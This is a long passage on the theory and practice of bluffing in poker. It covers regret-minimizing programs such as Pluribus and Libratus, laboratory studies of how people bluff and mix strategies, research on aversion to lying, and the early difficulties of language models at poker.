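Ann is dealt a 1 a third of the time. Including that factor would multiply every regret in the table by one third and leave the proportions the same. Her bluffing rate keeps changing after the third round, sometimes by a lot, but her average strategy over all the rounds settles. In Kuhn's game, the average settles at a bluffing rate between zero and one third of her 1s, as his solution requires.

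### What the theorem guarantees

A player's *average regret* is how much more the player could have won per round by using the best single fixed strategy throughout. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that their method drives average regret towards zero. Their upper limit on it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves the limit.

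In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose Ann has averaged *v* chips a round and neither player's average regret is more than ε. No fixed strategy would have earned Ann more than *v* + ε a round against Ben's past play, so none earns more than that against his average strategy. Ben gains what Ann loses, so by the same reasoning her average strategy earns at least *v* − ε against any strategy of his. These limits are 2ε apart, so when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε a round by changing strategy alone.

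The argument fails with Cleo in the game because her strategy and Ben's may have changed in step during training. Ann's results against the pair may therefore differ from how she would do against their separate averages. Low regret then guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed strategy while the others carried on as before. This is weak protection, because the definition includes the arrangement in which Ben and Cleo secretly agreed to show the same side of their coins and Ann lost a chip a round.

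Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved that with any number of players, the method learns to avoid strictly dominated actions, such as calling with a 1 in Kuhn's game, and then any actions that become dominated once those are removed. This result is more useful for poker. In a small poker game, Gibson found that removing such actions was enough to win a mock tournament.

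### From Cepheus to Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up, three together and then two one at a time, and the best five-card hand wins. Players bet in four rounds, one before any shared cards appear and one after each stage. In place of antes, two players make forced bets called the *small blind* and the *big blind*. The *limit* version fixes the size of each bet, while in *no-limit* a player can bet up to all their chips.

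Two-player limit hold'em has almost 10¹⁸ possible states. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced this to about 1.65 × 10¹² by grouping similar hands together, then ran two billion rounds of their method in under 14 days. By 2015 a program called Cepheus no longer needed the grouping. It ran a faster version of the method on 4,800 processors for 68 days and came so close to an equilibrium that *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on language models at poker, counts the two-player limit game as solved. No-limit hold'em was still too large for this, so Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and worked out a finer one for the later part of each hand during play, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Fortune (2019). In an interview quoted by *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown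 recalls that Libratus often bet more than the pot, which human players seldom did. Newman's 1959 solution had already included bets of that size. Brown also says that professionals now train with programs like Libratus.

### How Pluribus plays

Pluribus also starts from a strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the *blueprint*. At first, all six copies of the program play at random. In each round of training, the program plays out a hand, then reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have earned, a difference called regret. It can do this because it has every copy's strategy and can work out how each would have responded. Regrets from the random early play would distort the totals for a long time, so the program gives more weight to later rounds. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up one part in 5,050 of the total,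 compared with one part in 100 under equal weighting.

The program treats similar hands as identical and considers between one and fourteen bet sizes at a time. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144.

Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first round of betting. After that it searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress, and bluffing makes this search difficult in a way that chess programs don't face. In Kuhn's game, a program in Ann's seat might look one move ahead and assume Ben will call with exactly a third of his 2s. Bluffing and checking with a 1 would then earn the same, so the program could bluff every time, and Ben would soon learn to call every time.

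Where the search stops looking ahead, Brown and Sandholm let each imagined player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A plan with too many bluffs does badly against opponents who can switch to calling more often, so the search tends to reject it.

Pluribus also has to avoid giving away its hand, so before acting it computes how it would play every hand it could hold, taking into account how likely it would have been to reach this point with each one. It then takes the action chosen for the cards it has. The same calculation produces both its bluffs and its value bets, as Kuhn's indifference conditions did.

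Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors. Pluribus averaged 20 seconds a hand when playing against itself, about twice as fast as professionals.

### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Brown and Sandholm chose the opponents from a pool of thirteen, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study the program's habits and each other's. They shared $50,000 according to their results.

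In the other format, one professional faced five copies of the program. Darren Elias played 5,000 hands, as did Chris Ferguson, who co-wrote *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Facebook AI (2019), which worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, also reports a later match against Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus ahead by (big blinds per 100 hands) | Standard error |
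|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Elias, five copies | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Ferguson, five copies | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Loeliger, five copies | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Professionals regard 4.8 as a very high win rate. Luck could outweigh it even over 10,000 hands, so Brown and Sandholm used a technique that corrects for luck, for instance by subtracting an estimate of what a strong deal was worth. The corrected result still has a wide margin of error, with a two-sided 95 per cent interval from just below zero to nearly 10. A program that only broke even on average would have done this well about 3 per cent of the time. The combined result against Elias and Ferguson, 3.2 with a standard error of 1.5, is slightly firmer evidence. The result against Loeliger is not evidence of an advantage.

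Elias thought the program's main strength was "its ability to use mixed strategies", which people attempt but can rarely carry out with perfect randomness. Ferguson found it hard to guess what it was holding. It also made some plays that experts had thought were mistakes, such as opening the betting in a new round after only calling in the round before, which it did much more often than professionals do. Its play agreed with the experts' view that players should not enter a hand by just calling the big blind. It sometimes did this early in training but gradually stopped, except in the small blind's seat, where calling costs half as much.

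### Why did it work without a theorem?

Brown and Sandholm tested whether Pluribus could beat strong humans and did not claim that it had found an equilibrium. They chose that goal because, they argued, it isn't clear that equilibrium is the right one with six players. The matches show that a program can bluff well enough to win at a full table without analyzing human psychology or its particular opponents. They don't show how much it would lose to an opponent built to exploit it, or to two players working together. The five copies that played against Elias couldn't collude, since none of them adapted or had information about who else was playing.

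Six-player hold'em may also be an easier test than it looks. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the opening round, so many hands become contests between two players. The two-player theory doesn't strictly apply to these hands, because they began with six players, but it is probably a better guide to them than to hands where three or four people stay in. Poker also gives players little chance to talk or make deals, so it avoids much of what makes Diplomacy difficult.

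Dewey and colleagues therefore turned to Liar's Poker, a game popular with Wall Street traders, in which nobody can drop out. Each player holds some hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder can let the bid stand or, once, replace it with a higher one. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

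Their program, Solly, learned a small version by self-play, using a neural network instead of tables of regrets. Its method has no guarantee for three players either. In 100 hands against pairs of elite human players, it won 54 per cent of hands and gained an average of 0.17 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.15. It was competitive with them, but 100 hands are too few to show that it was better (*p* = 0.27). Solly replaced its bid in about 33 per cent of hands, compared with 8 per cent for each human. Expert players had not thought this a good strategy. A second bid can suggest that the first was a bluff, or rescue a player whose bluff has failed.

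The Liar's Poker study includes a test that the Pluribus matches lacked. Dewey and colleagues trained other programs to beat fixed copies of Solly. An early version of Solly lost about 1 unit a round to them, and the finished version lost about 0.25. Better-trained opponents might have found more weaknesses and won more. So a program can play level with experts and still have flaws that a dedicated opponent would find, and this could be true of Pluribus too.

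### When searching makes things worse

Refining a strategy in the middle of a hand can make it easier to exploit, because it changes what the earlier moves were worth. Some search methods provably avoid this in two-player zero-sum games, but Pluribus had no such guarantee. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows why the two-player methods don't carry over to games with more players.

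In one of the paper's examples, Ann's search finds a move that takes a chip from Ben and gives it to Cleo. Ann's result is unchanged, so the search detects no problem. But Ben could have avoided the loss by playing differently, so he now has a reason to change his strategy, and the players are no longer in equilibrium. The two-player methods check whether an opponent can do better than before. Ben can't, since at best he gets his chip back, so the only sign of the problem is Cleo's gain.

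Li and Huang measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium by the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. They proved that a search can increase this gap by no more than the sum of four quantities:

- what the searching player could already have gained in that part of the game
- how far the search fell short of the best available strategy
- how much the opponents could gain beyond what the blueprint had promised them
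- a term for changes in the players' total winnings, which is zero in poker without fees.

A program can compute the sum after each search and go back to the blueprint if the sum is too large. In three-player Kuhn poker, unchecked searches increased the gap by more than a small tolerance 80 per cent of the time. In Leduc hold'em, a small game with one private card each, one shared card and two rounds of betting, they did so 12 per cent of the time. With the standard two-player precautions, the rates were 29 per cent in Kuhn and 2 per cent in Leduc. Li and Huang's check caught every harmful search, but in Leduc it rejected 14 per cent of the searches made with those precautions, although very few of those searches were harmful.

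The check is fast, taking 27 seconds in six-player Kuhn poker compared with 170 minutes for the search itself. But it guarantees only that the refined strategy is not much worse than the blueprint, so if the blueprint is far from equilibrium, the refined strategy can be too. Li and Huang tested the check only on games far smaller than hold'em.

### Two programs that bluff at different rates

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, asked whether bluffing depends on how a program learns. Using Leduc hold'em with a full 52-card pack, they matched a program based on counterfactual regret with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates what each action will earn and usually takes the best one. The two programs trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000, which the researchers recorded. For most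 of the training, the counterfactual regret program won between 50 and 54 per cent of games.

The simpler of Začiragić and colleagues' two tests counted a raise as a bluff if the player had no pair and a private card below a ten. Both programs bluffed, the regret program more often. Nearly the same share of each program's bluffs made the opponent fold immediately. The researchers conclude that bluffing is a feature of the game rather than of the learning method.

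The experiment is good evidence that a program doesn't need a special bluffing rule, since the network bluffed simply because it estimated that a raise would be profitable. Von Neumann's Ann does much the same when she bets her worst hands. The similar success rates are less informative, because they depend on how readily each program folds as much as on how the other bluffs. Neither program had trained long enough to reach equilibrium, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them was bluffing at the right rate.

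### What a fixed strategy gives up

Pluribus plays the same way against a world champion and a beginner. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone's mistakes can be exploited in turn, and the known methods for spotting mistakes required far more hands than a human needs.

Kuhn's game illustrates the first reason numerically. Suppose Ann suspects that Ben folds whenever he holds a 2 and she bets. She still bets with every 3 and calls with two thirds of her 2s, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a 1. The table shows her average winnings in chips per hand both if she is right and if Ben actually calls with every 2.

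| Ann bluffs with | Ben folds every 2 | Ben calls with every 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of her 1s (equilibrium) | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| 2/3 of her 1s | 0 | −3/18 |
| all her 1s | +1/18 | −5/18 |

At equilibrium Ben can't exploit her, but she gains nothing from his timidity. Each extra bluff loses twice as much if she is wrong about him as it gains if she is right, so she needs to be more than two thirds sure that he is timid. She can also limit her losses by adding only half as many bluffs.

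*AlphaExploitem* is a program designed to make such judgements. It feeds a record of every hand it has played against the current opponent to a neural network, which can adjust the next decision. In training it faced its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and others too cautious. In Leduc hold'em it won about 1 big blind a hand from the flawed players, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained only by self-play and without the record. In Kuhn's game the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. In Leduc it also did better than the simpler program against weak players it had not met in training.

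Its developers, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, say that it gives up nothing against equilibrium opponents. This is reassuring about its skill, but it doesn't show that the program is safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium opponent, like Ben in Kuhn's game, doesn't punish most mistakes. The flawed players never changed their strategies, so a better test would be an opponent who plays badly on purpose and then changes, like the pool shark who preys on count-based learners.

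In two-player poker, a fixed strategy can guarantee that a program won't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. Pluribus had no such guarantee at a six-player table, so the case for its fixed strategy is more modest. Its opponents could not mislead it about their habits, because it did not adjust its play to them, and it still won.

### Can it deceive without thinking about beliefs?

The regret method does not model players' beliefs. In the worked example, Ann's bluffing rate rose when bets had earned more than checks and fell when they had earned less. Likewise, the copies of Pluribus that folded to a bluff in training did so because folding had worked well in similar situations. They had no beliefs about the bettor's cards, so one could say they were not deceived.

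During play, Pluribus calculates how likely it would be to hold each hand given the betting so far, and uses the result to stay unpredictable. These probabilities are what an opponent who knew its strategy would believe about its hand, so the calculation is a model of belief of a sort. But it is the same for every opponent and takes no account of what Elias or Ferguson actually thought.

Sobel's definition requires even less, since it depends on the opponent's beliefs and not on what goes on inside the sender. Začiragić and colleagues similarly define a bluff as a bet with a hand weaker than an observer would expect from that bet, made when betting pays better than checking or calling. They estimated the observer's expectations from the recorded hands, and the programs never needed them. A program like Pluribus can bluff by either definition, and it can deceive by Sobel's.

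Ettinger and Jehiel's definition is harder to meet, because it includes the deceiver's purpose. Pluribus profits when a professional folds the better hand, and training kept its bluffs because they made opponents fold. But training worked by comparing payoffs, so it would have kept the bluffs even if opponents had folded for some reason other than being deceived. Pluribus also plays a fixed strategy, so it never builds a false reputation to exploit later.

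It seems odd, though, to define bluffing entirely by what the bettor has in mind. Suppose Ann memorises Pluribus's betting frequencies and rolls a die to decide each bet, without thinking about Ben. He folds the winning hand because he thinks her bet means she has a strong hand. Most players would say that she had bluffed him, and they would probably still say so after learning that the die had decided her bet.

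## Human players: how closely real bluffing follows the theory

Pluribus could choose its bluffs with exact probabilities. Elias thought people try to do this but rarely succeed. Experimenters have measured how close people come by giving them poker games small enough to solve. A group can bluff at the right rate on average even if few of its members do. Someone who bluffs at the right rate may still follow a pattern that an opponent can predict. And a player who departs from equilibrium may be exploiting an opponent rather than making a mistake.

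### Too few bluffs and too many calls

In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), Rapoport, Erev and colleagues had thirty pairs of people play three small poker games. Only the player who acted first had private information, as when Ann held an ace or a two and Ben's nine lay face up. Each game had a single equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Neither the individual players nor the group as a whole followed it. Players with the private information bluffed too rarely, and their opponents called too often.

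Of these two habits, only calling too often is clearly a mistake, because bluffing rarely is a sensible reply to it. In the equilibrium of Ann's ace-or-two game, she bluffs with half of her twos and Ben calls half of her bets. Suppose she bluffs with only 30 per cent of her twos and he calls 60 per cent of the time. On average, each bluff then loses her 0.4 of a chip, so she should bluff even less. Each call loses him about 0.6 of a chip because she bluffs so rarely, so he should stop calling.

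Callers may be paying to satisfy their curiosity about whether the bet was a bluff, because players who fold usually never find out.

### Poker players and students at the same game

Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, compared people who played a lot of online poker with people who did not play. Their game imitates a common situation in Texas hold'em, in which a player with a weak hand bets, hoping to win the blinds at once. The pack has one ace and three kings. Ann antes one chip as the small blind, Ben antes two as the big blind, and each draws a card. Ann either folds or bets three chips. If she bets, Ben either folds or calls by adding two, so each has put in four. An ace wins all eight chips, and two kings split them.

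Both players should always put chips in with the ace. Ann's bet with a king is a bluff, since a king can at best tie. As before, the antes belong to nobody. When Ann bets a king, Ben has the ace one time in three, and she loses three chips. Otherwise he has a king too, and she gains three chips if he folds and one if he calls. If he calls with a share *c* of his kings, her average is

(1/3) × (−3) + (2/3) × [*c* + 3(1 − *c*)] = 1 − 4*c*/3,

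which is zero when *c* = 3/4. Ben, holding a king, gains two chips by calling if Ann also has a king and loses two if she has the ace. From his seat she is twice as likely to have a king as the ace, so he breaks even when she bets half of her kings.

In equilibrium, Ann wins an average of 1/8 of a chip per hand. If Ben could see her card, she would lose an average of 1/4 of a chip per hand, so hiding it is worth 3/8 of a chip per hand to her.

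Van Essen and Wooders recruited 34 poker players and 42 people without poker experience, all of them students. The poker players reported an average of more than four years' experience, and 61 per cent of them played online for over five hours a week. The poker players played only against each other. Each pair played up to 200 hands and swapped seats after every hand. Everyone started with 100 chips, and a player who finished with *k* chips had a *k*-in-200 chance of winning $50. Each chip was therefore worth 25 cents on average, and players had no reason to play differently because they were cautious or reckless about money.

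| | Bets with a king | Calls with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players, hands 1–100 | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Poker players, hands 101–200 | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| Students, hands 1–100 | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Students, hands 101–200 | 65.3% | 77.0% |

Both groups bluffed too often, the opposite of what Rapoport and colleagues found. The poker players, who had a few years' experience, called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate. They began closer to equilibrium than the students and hardly changed, while the students improved until, after about a hundred hands, the two groups' averages were statistically indistinguishable. *Blind stealing* (2015), the published version, also reports in its abstract that the experts' advantage was in their initial frequencies.

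Practice doesn't always help much. *Factors in Learning Dynamics Influencing Relative Strengths of Strategies in Poker Simulation* (2023) summarizes earlier laboratory work as finding that most people failed to improve at simplified poker, even with consistent feedback over many rounds. The students in the blind-stealing game may have had an easier task, since they made one decision in each seat and faced the same opponent throughout.

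The averages also hide large differences between people. In the first hundred hands, 18 of the 34 poker players and 30 of the 42 students bet their kings at rates too far from one half to be explained by chance. If everyone had played the equilibrium strategy, the test would have flagged only about two people in each group. For calling, the figures were 13 poker players and 19 students. Six of the 13 poker players called too rarely and seven too often, so their errors largely cancelled out and the group's overall calling rate was right.

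### Can an opponent predict the next bluff?

The equilibrium requires each decision to be independent of the ones before it. People are often bad at this. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 15 of 50 subjects made choices whose order was clearly not random.

Van Essen and Wooders tested whether the order of each player's actions was random by counting *runs*, unbroken strings of the same action. Too many runs mean the player switches too often, and too few mean the player repeats too often. In hands where the player held a king, four of the 34 poker players failed the test as the small blind and four as the big blind. Among the students, four failed as the small blind and three as the big blind. Chance alone would produce about two failures per group in each seat.

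Pooling the players made the test more sensitive, and it showed some pattern in the poker players' bets and the students' calls. But an opponent sees every bet and only some of the cards. When Van Essen and Wooders looked at the sequence of bets and folds without regard to the cards, they found no clear pattern in either group. Aces arrived at random and almost everyone bet with them, which helped hide any regularity in the bluffs. Van Essen and Wooders suggest that swapping seats also helped.

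A few people were still predictable. Three students bet every king, and four students and one poker player called with every king. Four students and two poker players always bet a king if they had folded the previous one. An opponent who noticed this would know, after seeing a fold, that the player would bet next time whatever the card, and should call that bet.

Order thus gave people less trouble than frequency, though, as in matching pennies, an opponent can profit from a wrong frequency alone.

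### Did anyone punish the extra bluffs?

The poker players bet 65.6 per cent of their kings over the whole match. When Ben holds a king against such an opponent, 57 per cent of the bets he faces are bluffs, and each call earns him an average of 0.27 chips, so he should call every time. But the poker players folded about a quarter of their kings, which would have been right against an opponent who bluffed half the time.

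The students bluffed with 69 per cent of their kings, and against that much bluffing a call earned 0.32 of a chip. Students were therefore right to call more than 75 per cent of the time, even though the equilibrium strategy calls less often than they did. They still folded more than a fifth of the time, which was a mistake.

The poker players lost nothing by overbluffing. Against someone who calls with 74.3 per cent of his kings, a bet with a king earns 0.01 of a chip more than folding, so they would earn about the same at any rate of bluffing. Each of the students' bluffs lost about 0.05 of a chip, or slightly more than a cent.

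Missed calls were slightly more expensive. If every opponent had bluffed at the group's average rate, folding kings would have cost each player in either group about four chips over the match, worth a dollar. Both options earn the same at a mixed equilibrium, so players who are already close to equilibrium have little to gain by reaching it.

They also had little evidence. Each poker player called with a king about 43 times and saw the opponent's card after each of those calls. Of those cards, 21 or 22 should have been kings against an equilibrium player and 24 or 25 against these opponents, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. Counting bets would have been more informative, since an equilibrium player bets in about 62 hands out of 100 and these opponents bet in about 74. An attentive player might have become suspicious towards the end of the match.

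Experts do exploit weaknesses that are easier to spot. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent’s Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied games without bluffing in which players do best by working backwards from the last move. Experts took advantage of inexperienced opponents who were bad at this, whether the experimenter had told them about the opponent's inexperience or they had to infer it from earlier play. So overbluffing probably went unpunished because it was hard to detect, not because players were generally unwilling to depart from equilibrium.

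Professionals think it is worthwhile to depart from the theory. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) distinguishes a school that tries to be unexploitable from one that tries to exploit opponents. It observes that professionals generally recommend a mixture, whereas academics have mostly studied unexploitable play. The headline of Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* makes the same point. A professional who bluffs less than the computed strategy against habitual callers is making the same adjustment as Rapoport's bluffers, and would do worse by bluffing as often as the theory prescribes.

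In a game as large as hold'em, players can know the optimal strategy only approximately. A computed solution holds for particular stack sizes, which change from hand to hand, so Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, proposes short lists of rules that people could apply to cases they have not studied. According to *Nashing in*, an article by the consultancy Frontier Economics, the most noticeable change when players began to study computed solutions was that they bluffed more often. That would make sense if earlier players had bluffed too little, but the claim comes from observers of the game rather than a count of hands.

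People also adjust their bluffing to things that may have nothing to do with how an opponent plays. In *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?* (Palomäki, Yan and colleagues, 2016), 502 people decided whether to bluff in simulated online poker against opponents represented by pictures. Participants bluffed 6 per cent more often at tables where all the pictures were of women, and men bluffed 13 per cent more often than women. The extra bluffing at all-female tables would be sound if women folded more often, but participants did not believe that the pictures had affected them, so the adjustment was hardly deliberate. Palomäki and colleagues connect the extra bluffing to the stereotype that women are weaker and more gullible.

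### Explaining the extra bluffs

Van Essen and Wooders' two groups settled at a bluffing rate of about 65 per cent, well above the equilibrium rate of 50. Ordinary carelessness is an obvious explanation. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players make an error less often the more it would lose them, and each player allows for the others' errors. In the blind-stealing game, errors lower Ben's calling rate from 75 per cent towards 50. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so Ann bluffs more.

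The model gets the direction of the bluffing right but the rest wrong. It cannot produce a bluffing rate above about 60 per cent, and it requires callers to call less than 75 per cent of the time, whereas both groups called slightly more than that in the second half of the experiment. The model is more useful for comparing the groups. When Van Essen and Wooders fitted it to each pair, the poker players' errors appeared to be smaller than the students', though the statistical evidence for the difference was modest.

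A second possible explanation is that Ben hates calling and then seeing an ace, on top of losing two chips. He would then call only if more of Ann's bets were bluffs, so the equilibrium rate of bluffing would rise. The annoyance would have to be worth 0.6 of a chip to raise the rate to 65 per cent. Van Essen and Wooders think this is implausibly large, but it is only 15 cents, and many people would pay that much to avoid feeling foolish.

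Supposing that Ann enjoys betting is less helpful, because her equilibrium bluffing rate depends on Ben's payoffs and not on her own. Ben would instead have to call more often to keep her from betting every king.

The design of the game may also have made bluffing look better than it was. Betting with a king works out better than folding two times in three, whatever Ben does with his kings, because Ann loses only to the ace. The occasional loss of three chips cancels the gains. A player who noticed how often bluffs worked, but paid less attention to the size of the losses when they failed, would bluff too much. *Factors in Learning Dynamics* found something similar in computer simulations, where players could learn to bet according to the true strength of their hands or at random. Sound play took over when the players learned from both wins and losses, but not when they learned only from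 wins. The students' improvement in the second half fits this account if they were slower to learn from losses. It doesn't explain why the poker players, who had already lost plenty of chips to better hands, stayed at 65 per cent.

### What real hands can show

Sixteen of the same poker players also gave Van Essen and Wooders their *hand histories*, the text files that online poker sites keep of the games someone has played. Those who chose to put money into the pot in more of their online hands also bluffed more in the experiment. A rate ten percentage points higher online went with a bluffing rate roughly ten points higher in the experiment.

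Following this habit in the experimental game is probably an error carried over from a setting where it made more sense, because the game has the same equilibrium for everyone. However, the sample is small, and the statistic measures how freely someone plays, not how often they bluff. A more specific statistic, which counted bets that might be attempts to steal the blinds, did not predict bluffing in the experiment.

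Bluffs in real hands are hard to measure directly because most of the relevant cards stay hidden. According to a UC Davis article on a study of online poker, a player wins without showing their cards if everyone else folds. A successful bluff therefore can't be distinguished from a strong hand, and researchers who count bluffs at the showdown see only those that failed to make everyone fold.

Kuhn's three-card game shows how misleading the selection can be. Suppose Ann and Ben play 54 hands, with Ann using the γ = 1 strategy and Ben using his equilibrium strategy.

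| Ann's card | Hands | She bets | Ben calls | Ben folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a bluff) | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 (a value bet) | 18 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Six of her 24 bets are bluffs, or one in four. But an observer who sees only the seven bets that reach a showdown will count four bluffs and three value bets, and conclude that she bluffs more than half the time. Her bluffs reach a showdown more often because Ben can hold the 3 only when she doesn't.

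With a full pack, one player's card gives much less information about another's, so this distortion shrinks, but others remain. A bluffer who gives up after an early call and folds to a later bet never shows the cards, which makes bluffing look rarer than it is. Opponents also call some players and some bet sizes more often than others. Correcting for all this requires already knowing a good deal about how people play.

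A player's hand history records that player's own cards in every hand, even the folded ones, so a researcher can count that player's bluffs but not the opponents'. Televised games with cameras on the private cards show what everyone held, but producers tend to choose the exciting hands. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* calls for an open database, like those chess players use, that researchers could use to model the average player. To study bluffing, they would need the database to include folded cards as well as shown ones.

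UConn Today's *Poker Has a 'Tell' About Strategic Thinkers* describes how Frey, Albino and Williams avoided the difficulty by instead using online hands to study how players take in information and how much they give away. They found that experts make good use of what they can learn without becoming predictable. This is consistent with the theory of good play and with the laboratory finding that opponents had no clear pattern to read, but it doesn't establish that experts bluff at equilibrium rates. Albino also cautioned that data from real games come with many possible confounding factors. One is that people who lose have more reason to quit before they become experienced, and only 10 to 15 per cent of the players in the data made a profit.

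### Penalty kicks, tennis serves and the laboratory

Sport offers a test of mixing without hidden cards. A penalty kicker chooses a side, and the goalkeeper usually has to commit to one before seeing where the ball is going. The contest is much like matching pennies, except that most kickers are better on one side. If a kicker mixes because the two sides are equally good choices, kicks to the left and right should score equally often, even if the kicker chooses one side more than the other. Researchers can check this by counting goals, without knowing the payoffs in advance.

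Van Essen and Wooders review several such studies, including those on penalties by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose and by Palacios-Huerta, and one on first serves in tennis by Walker and Wooders. These found that professionals' choices agreed with the theory, though Walker and Wooders noticed that even the best tennis players switched sides too often. Professionals have spent their careers on one such contest and play it for high stakes, so they have far more reason to get it right than a student playing for a dollar.

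Researchers then disagreed over whether professional footballers could mix as well in an unfamiliar game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij brought Spanish professionals into the laboratory in 2008 and had them play two abstract games, one of them O'Neill's. They reported that the footballers followed the equilibrium exactly in O'Neill's game and very nearly in the other, and concluded that skill learned on the field carries over.

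Levitt, List and Reiley tried to repeat the result in 2010 with American professional footballers and with professional poker players, and could not. Their footballers were further from equilibrium in O'Neill's game than students were. Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data and found that the footballers' frequencies were unlikely to have come from genuine mixing, because they varied too little from one player to the next and were too close to the predicted ones. Random choices vary more than this. If 20 people each toss a coin 100 times, some will get 43 heads and others 56.

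Neither game looked like football, and none of Levitt, List and Reiley's footballers spontaneously said afterwards that the experiment had reminded him of penalty kicks. Van Essen and Wooders therefore gave their players chips, blinds and the vocabulary of hold'em, to make it as easy as possible for them to apply their expertise. With that help, the poker players started closer to equilibrium than the students, but the benefit was small and brief, and they also brought their online habits into the experiment. The evidence so far favours the view that people learn to mix in a particular game and transfer little of the skill to others.

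### Do people dislike bluffing?

The standard models assume that players care only about their winnings. Many people also dislike lying, and if that dislike extended to bluffing, they would bluff less than the models predict.

Uri Gneezy measured the dislike of lying in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). A sender knew how two options would divide some money between the sender and a receiver. The receiver did not know the amounts, and chose an option after reading the sender's message about which one would earn the receiver more. The sender always earned more if the receiver believed a lie. Gneezy compared the senders with other people who could choose between similar divisions directly, without having to lie.

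| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the selfish option directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In every row, fewer people would lie for the money than would take it when no lie was needed. People also lied less when the lie did more harm. Gneezy concluded that people weigh their own gain against the harm to others and also dislike lying in itself. Hurkens and Kartik replied in 2009 that the results fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. If the senders were otherwise like the people who chose directly, then between 40 and 58 per cent of those who wanted the selfish outcome were willing to lie for it, and on either account the rest gave up money to stay honest.

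Players in the blind-stealing game showed no comparable reluctance to bluff. In the first hundred hands, only three of the 76 players bluffed significantly less than half the time, while 45 bluffed significantly more. The students kept bluffing even though they lost slightly more by bluffing than by folding. Experienced poker players might have been comfortable with bluffing before they took up the game, but that doesn't explain why the students bluffed so often.

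People's dislike of lying might not extend to bluffing, either because a bet asserts nothing, which is why Sobel does not count it as a lie, or because the rules permit bluffing and the opponent expects it. Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment helps to separate these explanations, since its senders made explicit false reports. Those who were free to choose lied nearly half the time, about as often as one would expect from people with no scruples in a game of pure conflict. Their receivers knew that reports might be false, whereas Gneezy's had been told nothing about a conflict of interest. This suggests that being allowed to deceive matters more than not having to say anything false. A more direct test would have people play the blind-stealing game twice, once with silent bets and once with a bet that required them to say "I have the ace".

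The players in Rapoport and colleagues' experiment did bluff too little. If they disliked bluffing and everyone knew it, the equilibrium effect would be fewer calls, with no change in bluffing. Suppose that in the blind-stealing game Ann would give up a fifth of a chip to avoid the discomfort of each bluff. If Ben knows this, he calls with 60 per cent of his kings instead of 75. Ann still bluffs with half of hers, because her equilibrium bluffing rate depends on Ben's payoffs, which have not changed. Rapoport's callers, however, called too much, which by itself was reason enough for their opponents to bluff less.

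## Language models: bluffing at poker and in a simulated crisis

Pluribus learned to bluff by playing, and the students in the blind-stealing game improved the same way. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, first learns about poker from strategy guides, forum posts, records of hands and other writing. Models such as GPT and Claude can therefore explain a bluff fluently before they have played a hand.

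### Advice about one hand

Suppose Ann posts on a forum that she held a 1 in Kuhn's game, bet, and won because Ben folded. She could write this whether she bluffs with a third of her 1s or all of them. Her strategy is how often she takes each action with each card in her *range*, the poker term for all the cards she might hold, and a story about one hand doesn't include those frequencies. Even a thousand such stories wouldn't supply them, because few people write about checking a 1 and losing an ante.

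In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) attribute much of language models' weak poker play to this mismatch. People mostly describe memorable hands or ways to exploit bad opponents, and usually recommend a single action even where the equilibrium mixes. When Wang and colleagues trained an open model on posts from the poker forum Two Plus Two, it learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb but did not reliably learn how to divide a range between actions.

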